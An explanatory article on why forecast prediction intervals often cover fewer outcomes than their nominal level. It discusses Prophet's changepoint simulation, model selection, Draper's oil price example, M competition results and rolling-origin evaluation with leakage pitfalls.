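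An analyst can produce the same result without changing the code by supplying the date of the shop's change as the only candidate. S then falls from 25 to 1, and λ rises from 0.02 to 0.5. The standard deviation of the simulated trend six months ahead rises from 0.010 to 0.051, although the fitted trend is practically the same. Adding candidates has the opposite effect. With monthly candidates over four years and one real change, the simulated variance is only about 4% of the variance in the history.

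The effect on coverage grows with the horizon. Suppose the shop's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and slope changes of 0.5 continue to occur about once every two years. If the current level and slope are known exactly, a 95% interval from Prophet covers about 90% of values six months ahead and 76% a year ahead. Most misses occur when the slope changes. If it changes once during the year, coverage at the end of the year is only about 45%.

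### A change shortly before the forecast origin

According to Facebook, stopping the candidate changepoints at 80% of the history leaves enough data after the last one to project the trend forward and avoids overfitting fluctuations at the end of the series. The user can change the limit with `changepoint_range`. Raising it to 90% halves the length of the last straight segment. With independent noise, the slope of a line fitted to that segment alone then has a standard error about 2.8 times as large.

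But if the real slope changes in the last 20% of the history, Prophet has no candidate changepoint at that date. It can only bend the trend earlier, at the last candidate, and by less than the real change. The forecast then continues with a slope between the old one and the new one.

The table shows how this affects the coverage of a 95% interval six months ahead for the shop with two years of daily data, when the slope changes by 0.5 and σ is 0.05. The values hold if the data up to day 584 determine the trend exactly until then, Prophet fits a straight line from that point through the last 146 days, and the penalty has no effect.

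| When the slope changed | Share of the change in the fitted slope | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days before the origin | 63% | 79% |
| 73 days before the origin | 31% | 45% |
| 37 days before the origin | 9% | 26% |

Nearly all of the misses fall on the same side. If the shop's growth has sped up, actual sales are above the upper limit.

The simulation does not allow for this error. Prophet simulates an average of five slope changes per 146 days of forecast, but its fitted trend has none in the last 146 days of the data. The simulated futures all start from the same slope, as if the trend could begin to change only after the forecast origin.

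Taylor and Letham show an example in their forecasts of Facebook event creation. They made forecasts from three past dates, using only the data available at each date. The trend had changed before the third date, but Prophet's forecast from that date still followed the old trend. A forecast that also used the most recent three months of data followed the new one. They found that automatic ARIMA, which chooses among models that predict each value from earlier values and errors, was also prone to large trend errors when the trend changed near the forecast origin.

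### Rigid trends and flexible trends

The prior scale τ affects both the noise and the trend in the interval. In their slides, Taylor and Letham describe the intervals from rigid trends as tube-shaped, because noise accounts for most of their width, and those from flexible trends as cone-shaped, but either shape can be wrong.

If τ is close to zero, the trend becomes a single straight line. Suppose the shop's slope changed by 0.5 halfway through the history. A straight line can't follow the bend, so the bend goes into the residuals and raises the fitted σ from 0.05 to about 0.062. This makes the interval 23% wider on every date than it would be from the noise alone, but it doesn't widen with the horizon. Six months ahead, the line is 0.125 too low, and a 95% interval covers only about 47% of values.

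A loose prior makes the intervals too wide instead. When τ is large, the trend bends to follow the noise, and Prophet then simulates equally large bends in the future. Taylor and Letham note that raising τ reduces the error on the fitted data but widens the intervals, and they suggest treating wide intervals as a sign of overfitting.

The extreme case is a fit with no prior on the changes. Suppose the true trend is a straight line, the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the history is two years of daily data. The 25 fitted changes would all be false, with an average absolute size of about 1. Six months ahead, the simulated trend would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, ten times that of the noise. Actual forecast errors would have a standard deviation of only about 0.056, because the last 146 days still determine the final slope fairly well. An 80% interval would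 be about nine times as wide as it needs to be and would cover nearly every value.

In that case a forecaster who checked only coverage would see no under-coverage, although the interval would be useless for planning. At the default τ of 0.05, a trend with one or two large changes gets an interval that is too narrow at long horizons, and a trend with many changes of similar size can get one that is too wide. Forecasts from past origins show which error is larger for a given series.

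## Uncertainty about the model and changes in the series

Even if a forecaster estimates every slope and weekly effect accurately, the model may be wrong, or the series may change so that the model no longer fits. These are the last two of Hyndman's four sources of uncertainty. The textbook formula leaves both out because it assumes the fitted model is true and will stay true. Simulation could account for errors in the parameters and in the choice of model, but Hyndman wrote on his blog, Hyndsight, in 2014 that almost nobody did this because it took too long.

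Chatfield gives five possible reasons why intervals are too narrow, and they largely match Hyndman's list.

| Chatfield's reason | Hyndman's source | Textbook formula |
|---|---|---|
| The errors are skewed or heavy-tailed, or the data contain mistakes | Random error | Counts it, but assumes a normal shape |
| The forecast depends on other variables that also need forecasting | None | Ignores it |
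| The analyst has not found the right model | Choice of model | Ignores it |
| The parameters are only estimates | Parameter estimates | Usually ignores it |
| The model changes during the history or after it | Continuation of the process | Ignores it |

Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, warns that intervals are especially likely to be too narrow when a forecast depends on other variables. Suppose a shop sells 20 more items for each extra degree of temperature, and its sales otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 50 items. If the temperature forecast's error has a standard deviation of 3 degrees, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 60 items to the sales forecast. The total standard deviation is then about 78 items, and a 95% interval that treats the temperature as known covers only about 79% of outcomes.

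### Choosing the best-fitting model

Suppose the shop has two models that fit its history about equally well. One predicts 500 sales for next Friday and the other predicts 560, and both give the forecast error a standard deviation of 30. If the models are equally likely to be right, a 95% interval from either one covers 95% of outcomes when that model is right and 48% when it is wrong, or about 72% on average. An interval that allowed for both models would use

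total variance = average variance within the models + variance between their forecasts

Here both variance terms are 30², so the total standard deviation is about 42. A forecaster who picks one model and discards the other drops the second term and gets 30.

Picking the model with the best fit also makes the first term too small, because some of that model's advantage comes from matching the noise in this particular history by chance. The selected model therefore appears to fit better than it really does. Chatfield reports that Picard and Cook named this the optimism principle.

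Suppose an analyst has 60 monthly values that vary randomly around a constant level, and 20 explanatory series unrelated to them or to each other. If she adds five of these series to her model without looking at the data, dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p gives the right noise variance on average, and a 95% interval covers about 94% of new values. If she instead adds the five that correlate best with the data, the estimated variance is about 16% too low, the five false coefficients add about 23% to the variance of the forecast error, and coverage falls to about 89%. The n − p correction accounts only for the five coefficients she kept, not for the 15 series she tried and rejected.

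Selection can also make a useless model look convincing. *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) describes simulations in which Adams tested 114 strategies for building a regression model on data where the outcome was unrelated to any of the explanatory variables. The p-value of the fit, which measures how easily chance could produce a fit that good, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that selected variables with either of two standard procedures, and well below 0.001 for the most opportunistic strategy.

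In the simulation on Free Range Statistics, coverage was close to nominal when the analyst specified the correct form of the model. It was noticeably lower when the software had to choose the form from the data, and the gap widened over the ten steps of the forecast. This was a mild test, because the software was choosing within the right family of models and the process generating the data never changed. The blog's author suspects that the most damaging mistake is choosing the wrong amount of differencing (modelling the changes from one value to the next instead of the values themselves).

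Differencing matters because it determines whether the intervals keep widening. A random walk without drift has a forecast variance of hσ², which grows without limit. If the series instead returns towards a fixed mean, keeping a fraction φ of its distance from the mean at each step, the variance is

σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²)

which levels off. The two are hard to tell apart in a short history. Fitting the second model to 50 observations of a true random walk gives an estimate of φ that averages only about 0.9, because a short stretch of a random walk seems to return to its own average. The table shows what happens to a forecaster who believes that estimate.

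| Steps ahead | True standard deviation (random walk) | Assumed standard deviation (φ = 0.9) | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 95.0% |
| 6 | 2.45σ | 1.94σ | 88.0% |
| 12 | 3.46σ | 2.20σ | 78.7% |
| 24 | 4.90σ | 2.29σ | 64.0% |

These figures allow only for the wrong width. The second model also pulls its forecasts towards the mean, which causes more misses.

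Chatfield describes a real case of this kind, in which two models, one differenced and one not, both fitted a series plausibly. The series then rose sharply, and the point forecasts were generally poor. The differenced model had much wider and more realistic intervals. The difference in width between the two models' intervals was much larger than any effect of parameter uncertainty. Chatfield adds that analysts sometimes treat a wide interval as a sign of failure, which here would have led them to choose the worse model.

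### The price of oil in 1986

Draper's best-known example shows how much uncertainty a forecaster can leave out by relying on one set of assumptions. In 1980, the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast the price of oil. They ran ten leading econometric models under 12 scenarios, which differed in their assumptions about supply, demand, growth and other factors. Their report focused on a "reference" scenario, in which the ten forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel and the spread between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on forecasts like these.

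The range reflected only the disagreement between models. It ignored the other 11 scenarios and the error that each model would make even if its assumptions were right. Draper added both. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 0.32 and each of the others 0.04 or 0.08, weighted the ten models equally, and simulated 100,000 prices. The variance of these prices had three parts:

| Source | Variance | Share |
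|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | 354 | 40% |
| Differences between models within a scenario | 363 | 40% |
| Error around one model's forecast in one scenario | 178 | 20% |

A standard interval includes only the last part, so its standard deviation would be $13 instead of $30. If the errors were normal, a 95% interval would cover only about 62% of outcomes.

The 20% share depends on Draper's assumption that each model's own errors had a standard deviation of a quarter of the forecast, which the forum had not estimated. He considered values from 5% to 30%, and by the same arithmetic the share would range from 1% to 26%. At any of these values, a standard interval leaves out most of the variance.

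Draper's wider distribution had a 90% interval from $20 to $92, which would still have missed the actual price of $13. That price was just below the distribution's 1st percentile of $14. Most of the extra width was toward higher prices, because the scenarios that moved the price most were cuts in OPEC production, which raised it. Draper argues in defence that his analysis made $13 unlikely but not impossible, so decision makers who used it would have hedged more.

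Chatfield says that ten models in the example produced intervals that all missed the 1990 price. But in Draper's paper, the forum produced only point forecasts, and the calculation is for 1986.

Adding more models and scenarios has limits, because an analyst cannot include every possibility, and no amount of data can raise the probability of one that was given zero. Draper points out that for ten yes-or-no observations, the set of all possible probability models has more than 1,000 dimensions, far too many to estimate from ten observations.

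### Coverage across thousands of series

Much of the evidence on real series comes from the M competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues compare forecasting methods on large collections of data. The first, published in 1982, had 1,001 series, M3 (2000) had 3,003 and M4 (2018) had 100,000.

Hyndman's coverage figures of 71% to 87% for nominal 95% intervals come from work on exponential smoothing that he and three co-authors published in 2002. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000), an earlier version of that work, applied the method to data from the first competition and M3. The method fits a range of exponential-smoothing models to each series and picks one with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It then calculates the intervals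 as if the chosen model were true. The shortfall therefore combines errors in the parameters, errors in the choice of model and changes in the series, and we cannot tell from the coverage figures how much each contributes.

The review *Exponential smoothing* gives a separate sign that model selection was a problem. On the 1,001 series of the first competition, the selected models had an average error of 29.0% at 18 steps ahead. A single model with a damped trend, which gradually flattens out, had an error of 21.7% when applied to every series. These are errors in point forecasts, but a worse forecast needs a wider interval.

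These results are for methods from about 2000. M3 did not score intervals, so the figures for M3 data come from later analyses. Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) write in *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* that the classical exponential-smoothing model from M3 lacks accurate intervals, whereas a Bayesian version by Bermúdez and colleagues produced them.

Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) write in *The M4 competition* that M4 was the first M competition to score intervals. Entrants could submit 95% intervals, and 18 did so for every series. The organisers measured the absolute coverage difference, the gap between a method's actual coverage and 95%. In the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, the organisers report that the two methods with the most accurate point forecasts also got their 95% intervals right. They knew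 of no earlier method that had done so "rather than underestimating the uncertainty considerably".

Both methods learned from the whole collection of series instead of fitting each one separately. The winner, by Slawek Smyl, combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. The runner-up, by Montero-Manso and colleagues, averaged several standard methods with weights that depended on the features of each series. M4 therefore showed that methods can avoid under-coverage on average, even across 100,000 varied series. But the absolute coverage difference can hide errors that cancel out. A method that covered 90% of values in half of the series and 100% in the other half would score a perfect zero. It helps to report coverage separately for different types of series, as *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) does for simulated series in its comparison of Google's TimesFM-3 with classical models.

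### Long horizons and long memory

In most simple models, the correlation between two values shrinks quickly as the time between them grows. In a long-memory series, it shrinks so slowly that values far apart in time still tend to be high or low together. The volatility of share prices is a common example.

Long memory makes averages over long periods much less predictable. If daily values are independent and the averaging period becomes 100 times longer, the standard deviation of the average falls by a factor of 10. In a long-memory series where each shock's influence after j days is proportional to (j + 1)^(−0.8), it falls by a factor of only about 4. A forecaster who assumes independence and extrapolates from the shorter period would underestimate the typical error by a factor of about 2.5, and their nominal 95% interval would cover about 57% of outcomes.

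In 2010, Zhou, Xu and Wu proposed a simple interval for the average of the next m values. Its limits are percentiles of the averages of all past runs of m consecutive values. Later simulations tested it on 260 observations with m = 130, which is roughly like using 65 years of quarterly data to forecast the average over the next 32 years. The 90% intervals contained the actual average only about 48% of the time, even when the series had short memory. Long memory lowered coverage further, to below 45% when the series also had frequent extreme values.

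Part of this shortfall comes from the short history. A series of 260 observations contains only two separate stretches of 130, so the past averages overlap heavily and are much more alike than independent ones would be. Resampling blocks of the history and smoothing the percentiles raised coverage in the short-memory case from 48% to about 78%. In the long-memory case, the same method added about 20 percentage points, but coverage remained very low.

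Results on real data have been better at moderate horizons. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on 136 annual series, such as inflation and GDP growth in different countries, each covering about 150 years. They started with 48 years of data, computed 68% intervals for the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this.

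For variables that tend to return to a mean, such as GDP growth, a model that relates each value to the previous one was reasonably well calibrated. Half of its coverage rates were between 61% and 80% at 10 years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. For variables that wander, such as interest rates, a random walk did best, with coverage rates typically between 58% and 77% at 10 years. No model did well for both groups, so a forecaster still has to decide which kind of series they are forecasting.

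No model was well calibrated at the 50-year horizon. The evidence at that horizon is thin, because the forecast periods ran from 1919 to 2020 and so contained only two separate 50-year stretches.

### Breaks after the origin and inside the history

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series. Chatfield gives the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war as examples of sudden breaks that changed many economic variables. He quotes Makridakis's view that predicting turning points in economic cycles is "extremely difficult or impossible", and concludes that no method of computing intervals is likely to succeed after a sudden change.

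A break after the forecast origin causes misses on one side, and they continue until the forecaster refits the model. Suppose the level of a series jumps by three noise standard deviations once every four years on average, at unpredictable dates. If a jump occurs between the forecast origin and the target date, a 95% interval covers the outcome only about 15% of the time. The chance of such a jump is 2% for a forecast one month ahead, so average coverage is about 93%. For one year ahead, the chance is 22% and average coverage is about 77%.

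A break inside the history can have the opposite effect. R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) explains that when a model leaves out a real feature of the data, such as seasonality, that feature ends up in the error term, which raises the estimated variance and widens the intervals. Leaving out a past jump does the same.

The table shows the result for a model that fits one constant level to a history with a jump of three noise standard deviations. The result applies when the history is long and there are no further jumps.

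| Share of the history after the jump | Interval width compared with the noise alone | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.35 times | 98.9% |
| 50% | 1.80 times | 97.9% |
| 25% | 1.64 times | 83.2% |
| 10% | 1.35 times | 47.5% |
| None (jump just after the origin) | 1.00 times | 14.9% |

Long after the jump, the forecast is nearly centred on the new level, and the extra width makes the interval cover too much. Soon after the jump, the forecast is still close to the old level, and the extra width isn't enough. Average coverage over many origins could therefore be close to 95% even though the intervals were too wide in some years and much too narrow in others.

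Prophet can over-cover after an old jump for a different reason. Its trend can bend but not jump, so it approximates a jump with a steep climb between two candidate changepoints. Take two years of daily data with a jump of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.05, both on Prophet's scale. If the penalty on slope changes lets the trend follow the jump this closely, the slope must rise by about 3.1 and fall by the same amount about 23 days later. The average size of the slope changes over the 25 candidates, λ, is then about 0.25. Six months ahead, the simulated trend has a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is larger than the jump, and the whole interval is about 2.7 times as wide as it would be from noise alone. If the series stays at its new level, the interval will cover almost every value.

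## How rolling-origin evaluation works

Each coverage loss so far was calculated from a known flaw, such as a missed changepoint or an unmodelled jump, but a forecaster with a real series doesn't know which flaws are present. Rolling-origin evaluation measures their combined effect. The forecaster picks several past dates, forecasts from each using only the data up to that date, and checks the intervals against the values that followed.

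1. Choose the longest horizon, H, and a set of past origins. The last origin must be at least H steps before the end of the data.
2. At each origin, fit the model to the data up to that date.
3. Forecast every horizon from 1 to H, with an interval for each.
4. Record a 1 for each actual value inside its interval and a 0 for each one outside.
5. For each horizon, average the 1s and 0s over all the origins.

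With K origins, the empirical coverage at horizon h is therefore

coverage(h) = (number of origins whose h-step interval contained the actual value) / K

The results form a grid with a row for each origin and a column for each horizon. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) build their R software, *conformalForecast*, around this grid. Step 5 averages each column, but the rows and diagonals are useful too. A row full of misses suggests that the trend had changed by that origin. Forecasts of the same calendar date lie on a diagonal, so misses along a diagonal suggest an unusual day. Taylor and Letham use similar patterns to flag forecasts for an analyst to inspect.

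Step 2 produces new parameters at every origin, so the coverage describes the forecasting procedure, not any one fitted model.

### From telephone lines to Prophet

Williams and Goodman described the procedure in 1971, in their study of business telephone lines. According to Chatfield, they fitted a model to the first part of the series and forecast the second part. They then moved one observation from the second part to the first, refitted the model and repeated the process. They collected the errors to set the width of later intervals. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, called the procedure "so tedious" that nobody seemed to have reported using it since. Ten years later Chatfield found it was still little used, presumably because it had needed too much computing power for the early 1970s. He thought it should be reassessed.

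The same kind of errors can also guide the choice of model. *Sliding simulation* proposed choosing a method for each horizon by its out-of-sample accuracy at that horizon. On 111 series from the first M competition, this approach beat the competition's best method by a large margin.

Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, complained that researchers had never formally analysed how to set up such tests, which made studies hard to replicate and compare. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin, re-estimating the coefficients and using several test periods. Few forecasting programs did this adequately at the time, but several R and Python packages now do. Rolling-origin evaluation is also called time series cross-validation or prequential evaluation (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022, *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*).

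Taylor and Letham based Prophet's version of rolling-origin evaluation, which they call simulated historical forecasts, on Tashman's review. Their main change was to use a few origins instead of one at every date. For the Facebook event series, they used nine origins, one per quarter after the first year.

### Why simpler checks fail

The simplest check is to count how many of the fitted observations lie inside the interval. The share is nearly always close to nominal, because the noise standard deviation is estimated from those same observations. For the shop whose slope changed halfway through its history, the fitted trend was too rigid to follow the change. About 95% of the shop's past values lie within 1.96 fitted standard deviations of the line, but a 95% interval six months ahead covers only about 47%. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition*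 found the same pattern in 1,001 real series. For the great majority of series, horizons and methods, the share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical figure during fitting and much higher in forecasting.

Moving the origin through the history doesn't produce out-of-sample errors if the analyst has already fitted the model to all of it. Gardner fitted each model once, then measured its errors at each horizon within the fitting data. The 95% intervals based on those errors and a normal distribution contained only 79.1% of later observations in 111 series.

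Ordinary cross-validation splits the data at random, fits the model to most of it and tests it on the rest. Taylor and Letham reject this for time series because the observations are not interchangeable. Most held-out days have fitted days on both sides, so the test measures how well the model fills gaps. In a random walk with step standard deviation σ, the best estimate for a single missing day is the average of its two neighbours, with an error variance of σ²/2. A forecast 30 days ahead has an error variance of 30σ², 60 times as large. An interval sized to cover 95% of the missing days would cover only about 20% of values 30 days ahead.

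Holding back the last year and forecasting it once, from a single origin, keeps the data in time order but gives only one result for each horizon, so measured coverage 200 days ahead is either 0% or 100%. Averaging over all 365 horizons gives a less extreme figure, but every forecast in the average depends on the same fitted slope. The forecaster also can't separate the effect of the horizon from that of the date. If the origin is 1 January, a miss 340 days ahead may be due to the long horizon or to December. A guide hosted by the R Project adds that an outlier or a level shift in the hold-out period can make a poor model look better than a suitable one.

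The first M competition used one origin per series, holding back the last 18 months of each monthly series. One origin was enough because the competition averaged over hundreds of series. A shop with one sales series needs several origins.

### Eleven forecasts from eight years of data

Prophet's documentation applies the method to the logarithm of daily views of American football player Peyton Manning's Wikipedia page. The data run from 10 December 2007 to 20 January 2016. The user asks for a first window of 730 days, an origin every 180 days and a horizon of 365 days.

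Facebook's code puts the last origin 365 days before the final observation, then steps back 180 days at a time for as long as at least 730 days of history remain. This gives 11 origins.

| Origin | Days of history | Dates forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Feb 2010 | 798 | 16 Feb 2010 – 15 Feb 2011 |
| 14 Aug 2010 | 978 | 15 Aug 2010 – 14 Aug 2011 |
| 10 Feb 2011 | 1,158 | 11 Feb 2011 – 10 Feb 2012 |
| 9 Aug 2011 | 1,338 | 10 Aug 2011 – 8 Aug 2012 |
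| 5 Feb 2012 | 1,518 | 6 Feb 2012 – 4 Feb 2013 |
| 3 Aug 2012 | 1,698 | 4 Aug 2012 – 3 Aug 2013 |
| 30 Jan 2013 | 1,878 | 31 Jan 2013 – 30 Jan 2014 |
| 29 Jul 2013 | 2,058 | 30 Jul 2013 – 29 Jul 2014 |
| 25 Jan 2014 | 2,238 | 26 Jan 2014 – 25 Jan 2015 |
| 24 Jul 2014 | 2,418 | 25 Jul 2014 – 24 Jul 2015 |
| 20 Jan 2015 | 2,598 | 21 Jan 2015 – 20 Jan 2016 |

The first window is 798 days long because the requested 730 days is only a minimum, and one more step back would leave only 618 days. In a discussion copied at Lightrun's *cutoff point calculation seems to be wrong in diagnostic notebook*, a user asks why an origin falls 43 days later than expected. This happens because the code counts back from the end of the series, not forward from the beginning.

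Each forecast shares 185 dates with the next one and 5 with the one after that. The 11 forecasts make 4,015 predictions for 2,165 different dates, covering 360 dates once, 1,760 twice and 45 three times. The real counts are slightly lower because the series has 59 missing days. Predictions for the same date have different horizons. For example, 1 January 2013 is 331 days after the fifth origin and 151 days after the sixth. Each horizon has at most 11 results, one from each forecast, and the overlap makes them less informative than 11 independent ones.

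If the user specifies only the horizon, Prophet spaces the origins half a horizon apart. The first window is three times the horizon or the model's longest seasonal period, whichever is longer. CRAN's 2026 manual still lists the same two multiples. For this series, a horizon of 365 days would give nine origins with at least 1,095 days of history each. A horizon of 30 days would give about 170 origins, 15 days apart, after a first window of about a year.

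### Choosing the settings

**Training window.** Prophet's function uses an expanding window, in which each fit uses all the data up to the origin. A fixed-length window instead drops the oldest data as the origin moves forward. An expanding window makes sense if the forecaster will use the full history in practice, and it gives the most precise estimates if the series is stable. Taylor and Letham warn that a longer history can make forecasts worse when the model is wrong, and give the example of forecasting a series that has a trend by its past average. If sales grow by 0.1 items a day, a forecast for 30 days ahead is about 40 items too low if it averages the last 730 days, and about 133 too low if it averages the last 2,598.

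With an expanding window, the origins also test different models. Prophet's 25 candidate changepoints are about 26 days apart at the first origin in the table and 83 days apart at the last. The simulated trend changes slope about 11 times in the year forecast from the first origin and about 3.5 times in the year forecast from the last. The last origins are therefore the best guide to a forecast made today from the full eight years. A fixed window would keep the number of changes the same at every origin, but then the live forecast should use a window of that length too.

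Prophet's documentation recommends a first window long enough to include every component of the model, which means at least a year for a yearly pattern. Two years is safer. Prophet's usual two-year minimum for a yearly pattern doesn't apply in cross-validation, which keeps the pattern at every origin if the full model has one. On Lightrun, a maintainer explains that dropping it would test a different model from the one in use. If the first window is shorter than the longest seasonal period, the code gives only a warning. A longer first window leaves fewer origins. With origins every 180 days, the Manning series has 11 origins after a first window of 730 days, nine after 1,095 and five after 1,825.

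**Spacing.** Placing an origin on every day from the first to the last in the table would require 1,801 fits instead of 11. Taylor and Letham point out that the extra fits would add little, because one more day of data hardly changes the forecast and the errors from neighbouring origins are nearly identical. This correlation doesn't bias the estimated accuracy. Too few origins, though, leave too few errors to judge the model by. Taylor and Letham suggest one origin every half horizon as a rule of thumb.

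For a one-year horizon, this rule puts every origin in one of the same two seasons. All 11 origins in the table fall between 20 January and 15 February or between 24 July and 14 August, so the forecasts 30 days ahead all land in late winter or late summer and provide no evidence about one-month forecasts for December. Spacing the origins 150 days apart would give 13 of them, spread over eight different months. Daily data have a similar problem when the spacing is a multiple of seven days, because all the origins fall on one weekday and all the one-day-ahead forecasts are for the next. That is fine for a shop that always forecasts on Mondays but misleading for one that forecasts every day.

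The longest horizon should match the decision that depends on the forecast. Taylor and Letham typically use 30, 90, 180 or 365 days. Prophet rejects any origin without a full horizon of data after it, so a longer horizon excludes more of the recent origins. In the Manning example, which uses a 365-day horizon, the last possible origin is 20 January 2015, although an origin in July 2015 could test horizons of up to six months. A second evaluation with a 30-day horizon moves the last origin to 21 December 2015 and tests short-range intervals on recent data.

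**Refitting.** Some models can use new data without a full refit. Exponential smoothing, for example, can update its level after each observation while keeping the same smoothing weight. This saves computing time, but the results then depend on one set of estimated coefficients, so Tashman recommends re-estimating them at each origin. Prophet has to be refitted to use new data because its forecast depends only on the date and the fitted parameters. If a company refits its model once a quarter but issues a forecast every week, the evaluation should follow the same schedule, or it will miss the errors that come from using an old fit.

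### Leakage

Hewamalage and colleagues define leakage as training a model on test data, or on any other data not available at the time of the forecast. In rolling-origin evaluation, leakage usually makes the forecasts look more accurate, and the intervals more reliable, than they would have been at the time.

Leakage can happen before any model is fitted, when an analyst smooths, decomposes or rescales the whole series and then splits it. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this on a simulated random walk, for which no method can truly beat repeating the last value. They decomposed the series into slow and fast components, forecast each component 20 steps ahead from 50 origins and added up the results. When they decomposed the whole series before splitting it, the slow components contained information about the future, and the method ranked best. Prophet's own scaling doesn't cause this leakage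 because the code repeats it at each origin.

Removing outliers in advance has a similar effect. If an analyst deletes the 2% of days with the strangest values, Prophet can't count them as misses. An interval that covers 95% of the remaining days and none of the deleted ones covers only about 93% of all days.

**Revised data.** Organisations often correct figures after first publishing them, so today's data may differ from what a forecaster had at the time. Suppose a series is a random walk, and the first published figure for each day has an error as large as a typical daily step. A live forecast starts from that figure, while the evaluation starts from the corrected one. The live one-day-ahead error has twice the variance, so an interval that covers 95% in the evaluation covers only about 83% in use. To avoid this, the forecaster needs copies of the data saved at each origin, and must also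 choose whether to compare forecasts with the first published figures or the final ones.

**Explanatory variables.** A forecast can use any variable whose future values are known at the origin, such as public holidays or promotions the shop has already scheduled. For weather, the forecaster would have had only a forecast. Facebook's code takes the test-period values of every explanatory variable from the actual data, so the evaluation treats them all as known. In the earlier example of a shop whose sales depend on temperature, the evaluation would measure coverage of 95%, while live intervals built from temperature forecasts would cover about 79%. A realistic test would use the temperature forecasts available at each origin.

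The code treats the capacity in a saturating trend the same way. If the analyst set it after seeing where growth levelled off, the forecasts from every origin use that hindsight. Changepoints supplied by the user cause a milder problem. The code drops any that fall after the origin, but it keeps one from the week before the origin, which nobody would have recognised as a change of trend at the time.

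A forecaster who tries many settings and reports the coverage of the best one tends to overstate its true coverage. Suppose 20 settings all have a true coverage of 85%, and each measured coverage has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 20 measurements will average about 94%. In practice the overstatement is smaller, because the settings share the same test dates and their errors are correlated.

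The solution is to choose the settings on early origins and report coverage on later ones, with no test dates in common. This uses up data quickly. If the forecaster tunes on the first five origins in the table, the last tuning forecast ends on 4 February 2013. The sixth and seventh origins come before that date, so the forecaster can report coverage only on the last four.

An archive of forecasts that an organisation actually issued avoids most of these problems. Wang and Girolimetto's electricity example uses an archive of the price forecasts that Australia's market operator published for five regions, 15 to 60 minutes ahead. Few businesses have kept such an archive, but any business can start one by saving each forecast with its intervals and origin.

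## Reading coverage by forecast horizon

A plot of coverage against horizon is easy to misread because the curve may be smoothed by the software and based on very few origins.

### Prophet's own example

Prophet's documentation gives the coverage of the default 80% interval over 11 origins in the Peyton Manning example. In the first row, labeled "37 days", coverage is about 68%.

Each row's horizon label is misleading because, by default, Facebook's code averages each row over a tenth of all the results. Eleven forecasts of 365 days give up to 4,015 results, so a tenth, rounded down, is 401. To fill a row, the code takes all the results at that horizon and adds results from shorter horizons until it has enough. With 11 results per horizon, this takes 37 horizons. The code drops the rows for days 1 to 36 because there are too few results at or below those horizons.

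The "37 days" row therefore averages coverage over forecasts from 1 to 37 days ahead, and the "365 days" row over forecasts from 329 to 365 days ahead. This averaging could hide very poor coverage at the start. If the intervals covered only 30% of values in the first week and 77% in the next 30 days, the first row would still show 68%. The curve also looks smoother than the data because neighbouring rows share 36 of their 37 horizons.

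Setting `rolling_window` to 0 gives coverage for each horizon separately, but each figure then rests on at most 11 results, so it moves in steps of at least 9 percentage points. Setting it to 0.019 pools about a week of horizons, or roughly 76 results, so the first row describes the first week.

The documentation also shows the first six forecasts from the earliest origin, 15 February 2010. All six actual values lie below the lower limit. Manning had played in the Super Bowl eight days earlier, and the extra page views probably lifted the fitted curve, so one origin can produce a long run of misses.

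The root mean square error in the same row, 0.705, helps to explain the 68% coverage. The six printed intervals extend about 0.51 on either side of the forecast, which implies that Prophet assumed a standard deviation of about 0.40. If the intervals from the other origins are about as wide, the root mean square error is 1.8 times the assumed standard deviation. If the errors were normal and centred on the forecast, 68% coverage would imply a ratio of only about 1.3. This difference suggests that a minority of very large errors, perhaps from surges in page views, accounts for much of the root mean square error.

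The documentation describes errors of around 5% one month ahead as typical, but these are percentages of the logarithm of page views. The average absolute error in the first row, 0.51, corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in page views. Coverage is the same on either scale, since a value inside an interval on the log scale is still inside it after both are converted to page views.

### Five stocks, one to five days ahead

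In *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024) measured Prophet's coverage at shorter horizons with many more origins. They fitted Prophet to the logarithm of the daily closing prices of Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Netflix and Walmart from January 2019 to January 2024. The first model used 25 weeks of data. At the end of every week, they refitted the model and forecast each trading day of the next week, which gave about 235 origins per stock. Their target was 90% coverage.

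They compared Prophet's own intervals with three methods that keep Prophet's point forecast but adjust the interval's width each week, broadly by widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a hit. One method sets the size of each adjustment with a betting scheme. The other two use gradient descent, one with fixed steps and the other with steps that shrink over time. The table shows the average coverage across the five stocks.

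| Days ahead | Prophet's own interval | Betting | Gradient descent, fixed steps | Gradient descent, shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% | 84.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 62.9% | 84.9% | 86.4% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 60.4% | 84.6% | 85.9% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 58.8% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 76.3% |

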